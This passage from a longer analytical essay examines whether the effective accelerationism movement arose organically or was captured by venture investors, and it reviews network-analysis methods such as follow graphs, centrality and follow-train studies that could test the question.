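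A reader objected in the comments below the notes. Suppose a doctor could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil, and explains the nitrogen cycle to justify this. The doctor's chemistry may be correct, but it gives no reason to let her die. Similarly, even if physics favours futures that use more energy, it does not follow that anyone ought to want them, and the notes give no reason why they should.

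The July text is politically vague. It opposes over-regulation and the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks), but it doesn't mention a bill, a regulator, a licensing scheme or open-source AI. By March 2023, regulators, licensing and open-source AI had all come up in the conversation with Andreessen, though no particular bill had. Bayeslord worried about licences for training AI models and called the chip supply the most fragile point for acceleration, and several speakers welcomed the leak of Meta's language model, Llama.

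E/acc had already moved some way from cosmology towards policy by the time Andreessen joined that conversation. Developments in AI are enough to explain the shift. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Llama had leaked only days earlier. Attributing later changes in e/acc's message to its investors would therefore require comparing them with its position in March 2023 as well as in July 2022.

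### Early reactions

The New Atlantis reports that the announcement drew approval, criticism and bafflement. Several users asked what e/acc was. Samo Burja, a political scientist, lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword but supposed this was unavoidable for Twitter subcultures. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers". The magazine does not date these replies, so they are little help in judging how quickly the news spread.

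According to Know Your Meme, a joke about an e/acc flag posted on 19 June 2022 had more than 200 likes ten months later. Of two posts about e/acc from mid-October, one had more than 170 likes after six months and the other more than 200. The site describes e/acc's spread in this period as "moderate virality". It presumably chose these examples because they had done well.

Bayeslord gave a more dramatic account, telling Andreessen that the label "went viral" "very quickly" and describing a "rapid takeoff" to Grimes. A few hundred likes could have felt like a rapid takeoff to someone used to an audience of five. But likes on a handful of posts don't show how many people had adopted the label, and Know Your Meme counted them in about April 2023, after e/acc had started to attract well-known visitors. The counts in 2022 were probably lower.

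e/acc spread partly through members labelling other people's opinions. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding platform Replit, recalled in the conversation with Grimes that Beff Jezos used to turn up in his Twitter mentions, and that other users told him something he had just said was e/acc. He eventually read the founders' writing and found that it expressed what he already thought. Anyone could recruit people this way, including people far better known than themselves. Masad's account also fits bayeslord's claim that the beliefs existed before the label, at least among people in technology.

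### Accident or design

The founders disagreed about how much of this they had planned. Speaking in front of Andreessen, bayeslord presented e/acc's success as partly accidental. He said the group had been too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, so it published only its principles. This happened to leave critics little to attack. "I think we were surprised by that," he said of the response.

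Minutes later, Verdon said that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". He had watched talented friends become depressed after reading predictions of AI catastrophe, and wanted a "viral ideology" that would make people build instead. He called this an "inverse design" of a culture, meaning he had started from the behaviour he wanted and worked back to the beliefs that would produce it.

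The posts of 2022 fit a joke label better than an engineered culture, although people who set out to make something popular can still be surprised when it works. Verdon later described his announcement as a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post. The July notes contain a lot of physics and nothing about how to spread an idea, apart from an invitation to follow the authors and listen to their Spaces. The founders probably developed a deliberate strategy as they saw the joke succeed. By March 2023 they were certainly thinking about technique. Verdon told Grimes that posts needed "high memetic fitness" to survive Twitter's algorithm, and bayeslord replied that they had only ever made their real beliefs catchier and had not picked beliefs for being catchy.

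Even if Verdon had planned everything from the first night, that would not make e/acc astroturf, because he was a participant rather than a hidden sponsor.

The founders' memories call for caution. They were speaking about ten months after the event, mostly to sympathetic people, and they had an interest in presenting themselves as outsiders whose idea had caught on by its own merits. The transcripts are rough, and some speakers appear only as question marks. Details also vary, with bayeslord describing a smaller audience and an earlier hour to Grimes than he had to Andreessen.

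Writing from 2022 supports the founders' account on the main points, though. The first tweets credited a group of friends, and the July notes refer to earlier public and private conversations and to the Spaces that the authors often hosted. An archived copy of swarthy's newsletter dates from 2 June 2022, so it wasn't written later to give e/acc a humble past. The founders' claims about the size of the early audience and the speed of the takeoff either rest on their word alone or conflict with the little evidence there is.

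### Whose grassroots?

When Grimes asked the founders to go easier on Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, Verdon objected that e/acc was the underdog. "We're just some anons on twitter, ex-big tech employees, we're nobody," he said. Yudkowsky had been prominent for years, and Verdon thought Yudkowsky's side controlled the minds of executives at companies worth billions.

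Verdon, the "nobody", had an impressive career. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, Lonsdale introduced him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, Google's experimental laboratory, where he had worked under co-founder Sergey Brin. Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Beff Jezos*, credits him with pioneering TensorFlow Quantum, a software tool for quantum machine learning, and says that he founded Extropic in 2022. Both descriptions are promotional, but they agree that he came from Google X. Verdon told Grimes that he and the others in the e/acc Spaces were all machine-learning engineers at big technology companies when the Spaces began.

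Few people had heard of the people who started e/acc. They were employees with managers, and Verdon described e/acc as a revolt by talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy". He said they used pseudonyms so that the public relations department could not censor their tweets. But they also belonged to the small, well-paid group that builds AI, and everyone else has to live with what that group produces. When Verdon complained that engineers felt hated, Grimes replied that discomfort is what having power feels like. She had already pointed out that many people whose lives AI would change did not know what was happening and had not consented to it.

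The engineers' grievance was also unusual for a grassroots movement. Verdon's colleagues wanted respect and freedom from their managers. They were not short of money, and he said "the whole system" told them they were making too much of it from technology that was bad for the world. These grievances are real, and people can organise around them without help, but very few people outside the industry share them.

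A movement can grow out of an industry in this way without the industry's leaders asking for it. People who do the same work have similar training, read the same arguments and face the same frustrations, so they can come to share an outlook by talking to one another. Their views will often suit the industry's owners too, since a regulator who stops a project hurts both the engineers who work on it and the investors who paid for it.

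The founders' interests also differed from those of the largest companies. Verdon accused "totalitarian oligopolists" of using AI safety to get rules that would shut out competitors, and predicted that a community of independent developers would beat OpenAI. Google and OpenAI are unlikely to have commissioned that message.

Venture capitalists had much less to object to. Verdon advised frustrated engineers to quit and start a company, and to trust that the "techno-capital machine" would reward anything useful. Venture capital firms make their money from engineers who do that. E/acc's founders were therefore giving advice that suited investors before any investor is known to have shown interest. They also had a plain motive of their own, because Verdon was following the same advice himself.

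The pseudonyms hid Verdon's business interest as well as the founders' jobs. In March 2023 he told Andreessen's audience that he wanted to develop "completely different substrates" for AI that would not depend on existing supply chains. His company, Extropic, was designing a new kind of AI chip. Listeners who knew him only as Beff Jezos could not have looked up his business and weighed his opinions accordingly, and the press did not name him until December. A founder's undisclosed interest is less serious than a secret sponsor, but it means that e/acc's early readers did not fully know who was speaking to them.

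### Money before 2023

There is no record of any investor, company or donor paying e/acc before 2023. Neither the July notes nor the founders' two long conversations in March 2023 mention such a payment. E/acc also had few expenses. Twitter Spaces were free to host, and Reletter's directory entry, *beffs newsletter*, lists two issues of Verdon's newsletter, both free.

The founders mainly contributed their time. Bayeslord told Grimes that they had done thousands of hours of Spaces by March 2023. Even two thousand hours since the announcement would average about seven hours a day, so he was either exaggerating or adding up several people's Spaces, but they clearly did a lot of unpaid work.

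The only sums on record concern Verdon's business. According to The New Atlantis, he left his job after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and eventually took out a personal loan to start a company. He bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for the business. The magazine gives no dates, and Deep Tech Week gives only the year of Extropic's founding, so it is unclear whether the company or the movement came first. Either way, the personal loan and the computers he ran at his parents' house suggest that he had no rich patron, although this account comes from Verdon himself.

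E/acc seems unlikely to have had a sponsor in the spring of 2022. A sponsor would have had to pick out a few anonymous engineers who were talking to almost nobody in the middle of the night, and even their better-known posts drew only a couple of hundred likes. The founders' silence about backers is weak evidence by itself, since they would have left out a secret sponsor.

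## What investors gave: endorsement, a platform and money

From March 2023, investors gave e/acc public praise and access to their audiences, and some later invested in its founder's company. Whether that makes them sponsors of the movement depends on what the money paid for. The test of whether they captured it is what happened to its message after they became involved.

### From a Twitter Space to a tag

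Marc Andreessen is the earliest prominent investor on record as taking part in e/acc. In the March 2023 Twitter Space that diyhpl.us transcribed, Replit's Amjad Masad asked him how he had come to it. Andreessen hesitated over the full label but called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that most accelerationists wanted to speed things up in order to break them, but that he wanted more growth, because stagnation since the 1970s had held back human welfare and turned politics into a fight over fixed resources. Verdon replied, "Nailed it," accepting as e/acc a view that included neither thermodynamics nor machine minds. An investor could evidently join without accepting the doctrine of July 2022.

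Early in the conversation Masad said e/acc had gone "super viral" because it named something many people already believed, but towards the end he called it "still kind of a nerdy thing" and complained that it had no slogan as catchy as the fear that AI would kill everyone. The second description fits better with the few hundred likes e/acc posts had collected in 2022. Andreessen's visit gave the founders a long, friendly public conversation with a famous man, who asked them what the leak of Meta's Llama model would change and whether the big laboratories or the "rebel alliance" of hackers would win.

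In the same conversation, Andreessen explained how a patron can transform a fringe ideology. He said Lenin spent 25 years as a crank writing articles that nobody read, until the German government put him on a sealed train to Russia with gold and funding. Andreessen warned against "scribblers" with a comprehensive philosophy and governments that get behind them. He was thinking of AI safety writers and European regulators. But e/acc also had writers of this kind, and Andreessen, a billionaire, was now listening to them. He doesn't offer them money or staff in the transcript.

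Andreessen's next contribution was a two-sentence tweet on 11 March, highly recommending a podcast episode on e/acc and AI safety with Beff Jezos and bayeslord, according to upcarta's *E12* (2023), a log of public recommendations. The tweet could reach people who would never have sat through a late-night Space. Andreessen spent no money on it and gained no control over what the founders said next.

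In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", and by the end of July he and Garry Tan both had "e/acc" in their profiles. An early version of Wikipedia's article on e/acc cites a Business Insider report of 28 July for the profiles. The Irish Times (2023) reported the same two tags in September and called e/acc the latest obscure philosophy to appear in user profiles. It found that some explanations involved thermodynamics and others concentrated on generative AI. Many people who saw the tag that summer probably had little idea what it meant.

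An "e/acc" tag in a display name appears beside everything its owner posts, so it continually advertises the movement. It may also give other people a professional reason to copy it. Mother Jones (2024) argued that the tag signalled to potential bosses and investors that its owner was vaguely transgressive and understood the industry. If that is right, every investor who adopted the tag made it more useful to people looking for investment, without paying or instructing them. Táíwò's account of elite capture relies on incentives of this kind. But Mother Jones gives no count of people who added the tag for professional reasons, and one would be hard to produce.

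The New Atlantis lists other well-placed people who took an interest, including Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the note-taking company Notion, Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the software company Intercom, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, Baker-White (2023) reported for Forbes that several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun aligning themselves with e/acc by December 2023.

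Tan went beyond a tag, calling Beff Jezos "brother" and, in September, co-hosting an e/acc panel at which Verdon, still anonymous, appeared on a screen as a bare-chested cartoon with bulging muscles. The Information opened its feature on the movement with a similar scene, in which Tan, Prucha and Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive convicted of fraud, looked up at the cartoon. The September panel put a pseudonymous poster in front of an audience alongside the head of the industry's best-known start-up programme. Mother Jones does not report who paid for it.

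Beff Jezos had 50,000 followers by December. Baker-White gives no earlier figure, so her article doesn't show how many of them arrived after Andreessen and Tan. But Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the article in The New Atlantis, told Marketplace that anonymous accounts drove much of the early excitement and that bigger names, including Andreessen and Tan, supported the movement later.

### The manifesto and its saints

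Andreessen's best-known contribution was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. In it, he declared a belief in "accelerationism", which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The essay never uses the terms "e/acc" or "effective accelerationism". Its explicit link to the movement is a closing list of 56 "patron saints", which Andreessen offered in place of notes and told readers to study.

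Two of the 56 are e/acc accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They come first only because the list is alphabetical by first name, which puts the three entries beginning with "@" ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. The list also includes Nick Land and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Zestular, who seems to have coined the name e/acc, is not on it.

Even so, Andreessen, one of the most famous investors in technology, had gone from using the tag without explanation to recommending the founders' writing. This brought them readers who cared about him and had never heard of them. But the essay promoted a different name, inviting everyone "to join us in Techno-Optimism", and sympathetic readers took up that label. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with some reservations and then explained what he meant by calling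 himself a techno-optimist.

The firm also promoted the essay on its own platform. Andreessen posted it on a16z's website and in his newsletter, according to *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023). He and Horowitz then discussed it on the firm's podcast, using questions from listeners on X, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). This was organisational support, with a company's staff and channels behind it, but it went to Andreessen's restatement of the ideas, which gave the founders of e/acc two lines in its list of saints.

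A month later, on Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed AI safety advocates. Andreessen used the movement's name the next afternoon, posting "E/acc!" A person familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, so the post was doubtful as a description of the dispute. But it was well-timed publicity for the movement, because far more people than usual were reading about who wanted AI to develop faster.

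Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, seems to have come later still. The undated web page for his podcast episode on e/acc names Verdon, which suggests that it followed the Forbes article of 1 December. By then e/acc was already well known in the industry. Lonsdale gave it a new description, as a way to bring about a cultural and then a technological renaissance in the West, and discussed how it could fit with religion. He also wrote that e/acc was "going viral among tech's elite", although its founder had told Grimes that he was a nobody.

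### Extropic's seed round

The largest sum connected with e/acc went to Verdon's company. On 4 December 2023, three days after Forbes identified him, Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment. Kindred Ventures led the round, and the announcement names seven other investment firms and fifteen individuals, including Tan, Masad, Prucha and founders of the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity. It does not name Andreessen or a16z, but it says that "several others" and "many more" took part, so they could have invested without being listed.

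These investors bought shares in a computing hardware company. Extropic planned a machine that would run generative AI more cheaply by using the random noise in physical systems, which ordinary computers spend energy suppressing. The announcement presents Verdon's work at Google as his qualification and does not mention e/acc or Beff Jezos. But it describes the company as "wielding the techno-capital machine", a phrase readers of his tweets would have recognised. VCBacked's *Extropic AI*, an entry in a commercial funding database, lists no later round, though such databases are often incomplete.

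Some of this money arguably supported the movement. Verdon was e/acc's main voice, and he had started his company, Extropic, with a personal loan. Investment in the company gave him standing and presumably a salary, which made it easier to continue as Beff Jezos. Dodds reports that Extropic also co-sponsored an e/acc party in November 2023, so at least some of the company's money reached the movement. Dodds does not give the amount, and it is unclear whether the seed investors had paid in by then.

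The case against treating the investment as sponsorship of e/acc is stronger. The round came eighteen months after e/acc got its name, and the investors received a stake in a company that might make them rich even if the movement disappeared. A hardware start-up with engineers from Amazon, IBM and Nvidia could easily spend $14.1 million on its own business. Its contribution to the party looks like ordinary marketing, since it might want to hire the people who attended. E/acc may also have helped Verdon meet investors. That is plausible for Masad, who knew him from Twitter Spaces, although a physicist with Verdon's record could probably have raised money without his online persona.

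The investments raise a problem of disclosure. Tan and Masad supported e/acc under their own names, but Extropic, the company run by e/acc's founder, announced only in December that they were investors. The announcement does not give the dates of their investments. If Tan invested before the September panel, he was promoting a movement there while partly owning its anonymous leader's company. His audience would have wanted to know that, but he need not have meant to deceive them, because he could not have declared the stake without revealing who Beff Jezos was.

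Dodds, Mother Jones, The New Atlantis and Molly White in Citation Needed report no grant, paid staff or organisation devoted to promoting e/acc. White and Mother Jones were hostile to the movement, so they would have had reason to report such support if they had found it. The only business Dodds describes under the movement's name is a merchandise store that sold hoodies. All these writers could have missed secret payments.

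E/acc's opponents in effective altruism had more institutional support. They had foundations, staffed offices and billionaire donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and the philosopher Émile Torres described effective altruism to Dodds as an ecosystem with "billions and billions of dollars". Tan knew how to build an organisation when he wanted one. He supported the launch of GrowSF, a political committee that works on housing, homelessness and public safety in San Francisco, which The New Atlantis treats as a separate project with its own aims. His support for e/acc consisted of a tag, a panel and some money for Verdon's hardware.

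### Did the message change?

Andreessen's manifesto is the fullest statement of these ideas by an investor, and it can be set beside the founders' notes of July 2022.

| Subject | Founders' notes, July 2022 | Andreessen's manifesto, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Why accelerate | Physics favours whatever captures more energy | Growth makes people better off |
| Human beings | No particular loyalty to biological life | Machines serve people, whose numbers could exceed 50 billion |
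| Machine consciousness | Essential to the argument | Not discussed |
| Markets | A form of intelligence | A form of intelligence, and the best cure for poverty |
| Opponents | Over-regulation and the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism | Central planning, the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and others |
| Current bills | None named | None named |

Andreessen kept a good deal of the founders' thinking. He wanted to place intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and drive both "to infinity". He also listed "embracing variance" among his values, which seems odd without Verdon's evolutionary argument against regulation. Verdon had made that argument to him in March and told listeners to "embrace the variance". The founders seem to have influenced Andreessen on these points.

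The most important difference concerns people, and it begins to appear in the March transcript. Andreessen summarized Nick Land's view as being that the combined system of technology and capital has its own goals and has enslaved mankind. Masad replied that in e/acc the system was a "thing that keeps giving". "It's actually good," said Andreessen, and Masad said this was the "effective" part of effective accelerationism. A few minutes earlier, Verdon had said the word meant being effective at contributing to the machine, but neither founder objected to Masad's version. Seven months later, the manifesto credited Land with the idea of a techno-capital machine and called the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

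An investor had good reason to prefer this version. Legislators and customers are unlikely to warm to a philosophy that allows for replacing the human body, while cheaper goods and higher wages are easy to defend. The manifesto's economic arguments also flatter the industry. Andreessen cited the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, and concluded that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". The founders had never needed to show that technology companies were generous, because they believed the universe favored what the companies were doing.

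The list of enemies also became longer and more corporate. It included "social responsibility", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for the work of keeping abuse off platforms. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that Andreessen's firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety workforce. The list is therefore a poor guide to what his companies did. It reads more like a collection of things that had annoyed him, and it is much further from the concerns of July 2022 than anything he wrote about markets.

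But three facts weaken the claim that he took over the message. First, a human-centred version already existed. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres quotes Verdon and his colleagues as wanting to "increase human flourishing" through population and economic growth, and according to the July notes, only some members wanted to leave biology behind. Second, the founders did not give up their own version. In December 2023 Verdon told Baker-White that the goal was to enlarge civilisation "as measured in terms of its energy production and consumption". He also still worried, as he had in March, that a single company would end up controlling AI. Third, the manifesto does not mention licensing or open-source models, the two issues on which a movement working for investors might have been most useful.

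Tan's description of e/acc as nonpartisan, in a reply preserved by the Xenogothic blog, changed even less. Beff Jezos himself said that the old conflict between left and right had given way to one over acceleration. In an informal Twitter poll reported in The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", which Meyer (2023) fairly disputes in the headline *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Opposing the regulation of an industry is a political position, even if people in both parties hold it.

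Verdon's message once came very close to what investors wanted. On the weekend of Altman's firing, he advised followers to make sure that their company boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Nothing in the July notes concerned company boards. The same weekend, the venture capitalist David Sacks called for OpenAI's board to be replaced by founders and investors with "skin in the game". But Verdon hardly needed a patron to prompt him. He disliked effective altruists and ran a start-up with its own board, and a board with members from the effective altruist movement had just dismissed the most famous executive in AI.

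The better evidence for capture is how outsiders came to define e/acc. White summarises Andreessen's claim that people who hold back life-saving AI are no better than murderers, and writes that "this is the core belief of effective accelerationism". Mother Jones calls his manifesto the culmination of the movement. Both writers also quote the founders, so they knew of an older text. But for many of their readers, e/acc must have meant a venture capitalist's manifesto that never mentions it by name. Andreessen made this possible by writing the manifesto and adopting the e/acc tag, and his critics did much to identify the movement with it.

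### The "veneer" criticism and its replies

White calls e/acc a veneer because, she argues, Silicon Valley's philosophies always justify their followers becoming very rich. She asks which billionaires have adopted one and then found their own fortunes indefensible. She suspects that the physics in e/acc is there to impress technologists, who trust anything that sounds scientific. She reads Andreessen's manifesto as nostalgic despite its futuristic language. In her account, he faced workers who were organising, legislators who no longer trusted the industry and a firm whose cryptocurrency investments had hurt its reputation, and he wanted to return to a time when people revered technology founders.

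Mother Jones makes a similar case, reporting that Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of AI companies and that Y Combinator had backed dozens more since the start of 2023. The magazine argues that e/acc appeals to such people because it sets no measure of a better world, so whatever future the industry produces counts as the right one. It also quotes Beff Jezos calling charitable donations "a waste" and recommending investment in "inspiring startups" instead. Business Insider notes more mildly that many of e/acc's proponents were venture capitalists, founders and engineers who stood to gain financially.

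Torres agrees that e/acc is intensely pro-capitalist but explains it differently. The Truthdig article describes e/acc as a variant within a family of techno-utopian ideologies that had spread through Silicon Valley over some twenty years. One of them, Extropianism, was a libertarian movement for improving humanity through technology, and Verdon's company took its name from a word the Extropians had popularised. Effective altruism belongs to the same family, so Torres regards its quarrel with e/acc as a "family dispute". This account is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors needed e/acc to justify their interests. Silicon Valley had produced suitable philosophies for decades, and the founders and investors could have drawn on the same ones independently.

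White is right that the investors' beliefs match their interests. But this is weak evidence about e/acc's origins, because the match would be just as close if investors had invented e/acc, taken it over, or come across it and liked it. Her question about sacrifice is a better test. Andreessen and Tan faced some ridicule at most for using the tag. Verdon took a risk when he left Google to start a company, but he hoped to own a valuable one. None of the leading figures is known to have sacrificed anything for e/acc that he did not expect to recover.

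Defenders of the investors can argue that open endorsement is the opposite of astroturfing, and for Andreessen the argument holds. The broadband companies in the net neutrality case paid to make their own opinion look like the public's. Andreessen signed his manifesto, put it on his firm's website and kept the tag in his profile, so his readers knew that a venture capitalist was arguing for light regulation of his own investments. The argument is weaker for Tan and Masad, at least for any period when they owned shares in Extropic and the public did not know it. Defenders can also point out that even Mother Jones accepts that e/acc began with a few anonymous Twitter accounts.

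American Affairs criticises journalists and scholars who assume that either love of money or an engineer's obsession with technology explains everything the industry does. Andreessen mentioned a more personal motive in the March Space. He was a young and publicly visible technologist when Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was mailing bombs to people he associated with modern technology. Andreessen considered himself an obvious target and said he had not opened his mail since. He raised this while arguing that someone who truly believed the world was about to end would do anything to prevent it. His fear seems sincere, even if he also wants his investments to do well.

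Finally, Andreessen held similar views before e/acc existed. Lichtenberg places him in the accelerationist camp years before 2023 and cites two earlier essays, "Why Software Is Eating the World" from 2011 and "It's Time to Build" from 2020. The 2011 essay is weak evidence, since The New Atlantis describes it as a forecast about industries going digital, with no particular plan for the future. The 2020 essay is stronger evidence. *It's Time To Build... But Build What?*, a post on an investor's blog, traces some of accelerationism's ideas to it, and Andreessen ended his manifesto with the phrase "It's time to build." He therefore did not get his enthusiasm for building from e/acc's founders or invent it in 2023 to fend off AI regulation.

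This last reply helps defend Andreessen against the charge of opportunism, but it doesn't explain why he bothered with e/acc. He already had the opinions, a firm with its own media and a far larger audience than Beff Jezos. But he lacked evidence that younger engineers, with no visible stake in his investments, had reached the same conclusions by themselves. That evidence is useful to an investor arguing against regulation only if the engineers are independent of him, so Andreessen had a reason to praise e/acc in public but no reason to pay the people behind it.

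## What follower networks can and cannot show

Network data could show how many of e/acc's followers arrived after Andreessen, Tan and other famous people endorsed it, and whether its members had already formed a community by then. Researchers have methods for answering both questions, but no published study appears to have applied them to e/acc. The public evidence is mainly two follower counts for one account, a few counts of likes and loose descriptions of the movement's size.

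### The follow graph

A follow graph maps which accounts on a social network follow which others. Each account is a point, and each follow is an arrow from the follower to the account followed. *Network Statistics* describes a public dataset of 11.3 million Twitter accounts and about 85 million follows. Each follow is stored as a line such as "1,2", which means that user 1 follows user 2.

Researchers can search the map for communities, meaning groups whose members follow one another more than they follow outsiders. *The Australian Twittersphere in 2016*, by Bruns, Moon and colleagues, did this for the 255,000 best connected of the 3.72 million Australian accounts it identified. If e/acc was a subculture before investors took it up, the accounts carrying its tag should have formed such a community by early 2023. If famous people created the appearance of a subculture, most tagged accounts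 would follow Andreessen and Tan but few would follow each other.

A tight cluster of e/acc accounts would not prove that anyone had organised it. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.1 million accounts matched to US voter records, found that living near someone was the best predictor of following them. Programmers in San Francisco who supported e/acc would probably have followed many of the same people even if the label had never existed. A fair test would compare them with programmers in the same city who did not use the label.

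Centrality measures how important an account is within the graph. The simplest version counts followers. Eigenvector centrality also considers who the followers are, so that a follow from a well-connected account is worth more than one from an account nobody reads. Its formula is

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the score of account i, and Aⱼᵢ is 1 if account j follows account i and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the scores of i's followers. The constant λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of follows, rescales the scores so that all the equations hold at once. To find the scores, a computer starts by giving every account the same score. It then replaces each account's score with the sum of its followers' scores, rescales the results, and repeats until the scores settle.

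In an invented network of five people, every follow is mutual. Ana, Ben and Cal all follow one another, and Dee follows Ana and Eve. Ben and Dee have two followers each, one of whom is Ana. But if Ana's score is 1, Ben's is about 0.82 and Dee's about 0.57, because Ben's other follower, Cal, is better connected than Dee's other follower, Eve.

Monthly centrality scores could help distinguish an organic subculture from a captured one. In a captured subculture, bayeslord and the other early accounts would start near the centre and become less central as members turned their attention to investors. A graph collected today could not show this change, since Twitter does not publish when one account followed another.

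### Reposts and coordinated accounts

Follows show whose posts could reach people, and reposts show what they passed on. A repost cascade is the set of reposts that descend from one original post. It looks like a star if nearly everyone reposted from one large account, and like a branching tree if the post spread from friend to friend. Twitter's records credit every repost to the original author, so researchers usually have to infer the post's route from the follow graph and the times of the reposts.

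*How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X* (2025), a study of German Twitter, separates "influencers", whose posts are retweeted most, from "multipliers", who retweet most. In e/acc, a handful of influencers and a few hundred multipliers could fill many people's feeds. If most e/acc posts spread through direct retweets of Andreessen, that would support the view that attention made a small group look large. Posts that started with the founders and spread from one small account to another would support the view that e/acc is an organic subculture.

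Keller, Schoch and their colleagues found that duplicate posts made at the same moment are the best-tested sign of a paid campaign. Another sign is unusually frequent interaction within a group. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) examined a network of fake accounts called fox8 and estimated a 0.2% chance that one of them would reply to another. The chance was 0.016%, about a twelfth as high, among 7,972 accounts outside the botnet that had posted the phrase "as an ai language model", many of which belonged to people interested in AI.

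That test would work badly on e/acc on its own. The founders and their friends spent long nights talking in Twitter Spaces, so they would reply to each other far more often than strangers with a shared interest would. But friendship would not explain dozens of accounts created on the same day, or identical posts made within the same few seconds.

### Follow trains

The clearest published attempt to measure how a mention affects an account concerns supporters of Donald Trump. In *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2021) studied "follow trains", posts that list many like-minded accounts so that readers will follow them all. They counted a tweet as a train if it mentioned at least nine accounts and included an image or other media. They called the accounts that posted trains "conductors" and the listed accounts "riders".

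They chose 394 riders and compared how fast each gained followers before and after a train mentioned it. For the earlier rate, they divided each account's follower count by its age in days. For the later rate, they took the highest follower count they could find in the 48 hours after the train and converted the gain into a daily figure. The median rider gained followers about six times as fast after the mention.

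The true effect may well have been smaller. A lifetime average is a poor baseline for an account that has recently become popular. If an account gained almost no followers for three years and then 30 a day in its fourth, its growth would seem to speed up when a train mentioned it that year, even if the train brought no one. Choosing the highest count also makes a large result more likely, and Torres-Lugo and colleagues did not repeat this test on similar accounts that no train had mentioned.

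The formula also counts new followers from the rider's last tweet before the train, which could be almost a day earlier, but divides them only by the time since the train. Suppose an account gains a steady ten followers a day and happens to tweet 20 hours before the train and 4 hours after it. The formula divides a full day's ten followers by 4 hours and gives a rate of 60 a day, six times the true one. Gaps this uneven were probably uncommon among people who tweeted constantly, but the calculation can easily produce a jump where there was none.

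Other results in the same study are much more convincing because they include comparison groups. Twitter's limits on data requests made checking every pair of accounts impractical, so Torres-Lugo and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs from each group. At least one account followed the other in 50.3% of pairs of conductors, 8.2% of pairs of riders and 2.8% of pairs of ordinary pro-Trump accounts. An automated detector rated 39.4% of conductors as bot-like, compared with 5.3% of the ordinary accounts.

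Comparison can also remove a suspicion. The suspension of 15% of the train accounts by January 2021 does not prove abuse, because Twitter had also suspended 24% of a group of people who had only one thing in common, a game of sharing screenshots of their phones.

The sampling method would suit e/acc. If 2,000 accounts carried the tag, they would form almost two million pairs, but checking 5,000 random pairs would be enough to estimate the share with a follow between them to within about one percentage point. Andreessen's list of "patron saints" somewhat resembled a follow train, since it gave readers the Twitter handles of two living people to look up. But conductors and riders commonly promote each other, and Andreessen had little need for bayeslord to send him followers.

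### The QAnon accounts

People ask whether e/acc is grassroots or astroturf. In *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare*, Dilley, Welna and Foster (2021) tried to answer the same question about QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump secretly fights a cabal of child abusers. They picked 128 accounts by hand, partly for signs of influence such as many followers, and calculated each one's eigenvector centrality from its connections with the others.

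The correlation between centrality and number of followers was 0.52, so follower counts accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in centrality (0.52² ≈ 0.27). Accounts with more followers tended to be more central, but many were more or less central than their follower counts would suggest.

In a later and larger sample, Dilley and colleagues isolated about 110 closely connected accounts and found that the more central ones tended to have fewer followers (a correlation of −0.34). They called this the opposite of typical behaviour and took it as evidence of astroturfing. But they had built the group by starting with the most central accounts, removing several famous ones, including Rudy Giuliani's, and adding 62 that had interacted with the rest at least 30 times. Removing celebrities and adding devoted fans could easily turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

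Dilley and colleagues' evidence from growth has a similar weakness. Younger accounts gained followers faster, and one had attracted about 2,500 a day in its first ten days. They considered such rates a sign of inauthentic promotion, but a ten-day-old account could hardly get into a sample of influential accounts unless it had grown quickly. They had other reasons to suspect coordination, including very heavy traffic among the central accounts, and they may be right about QAnon, but the correlations alone do not establish coordination.

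In e/acc's case, a negative correlation between audience size and ties to ordinary members would be almost meaningless. Andreessen was famous long before e/acc existed, and most of his followers presumably came for other reasons. He could have an enormous audience and few ties to ordinary members, while an engineer with 900 followers talked to all of those members every night. An unpaid subculture with one celebrity admirer would show this pattern.

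### Measuring an endorsement

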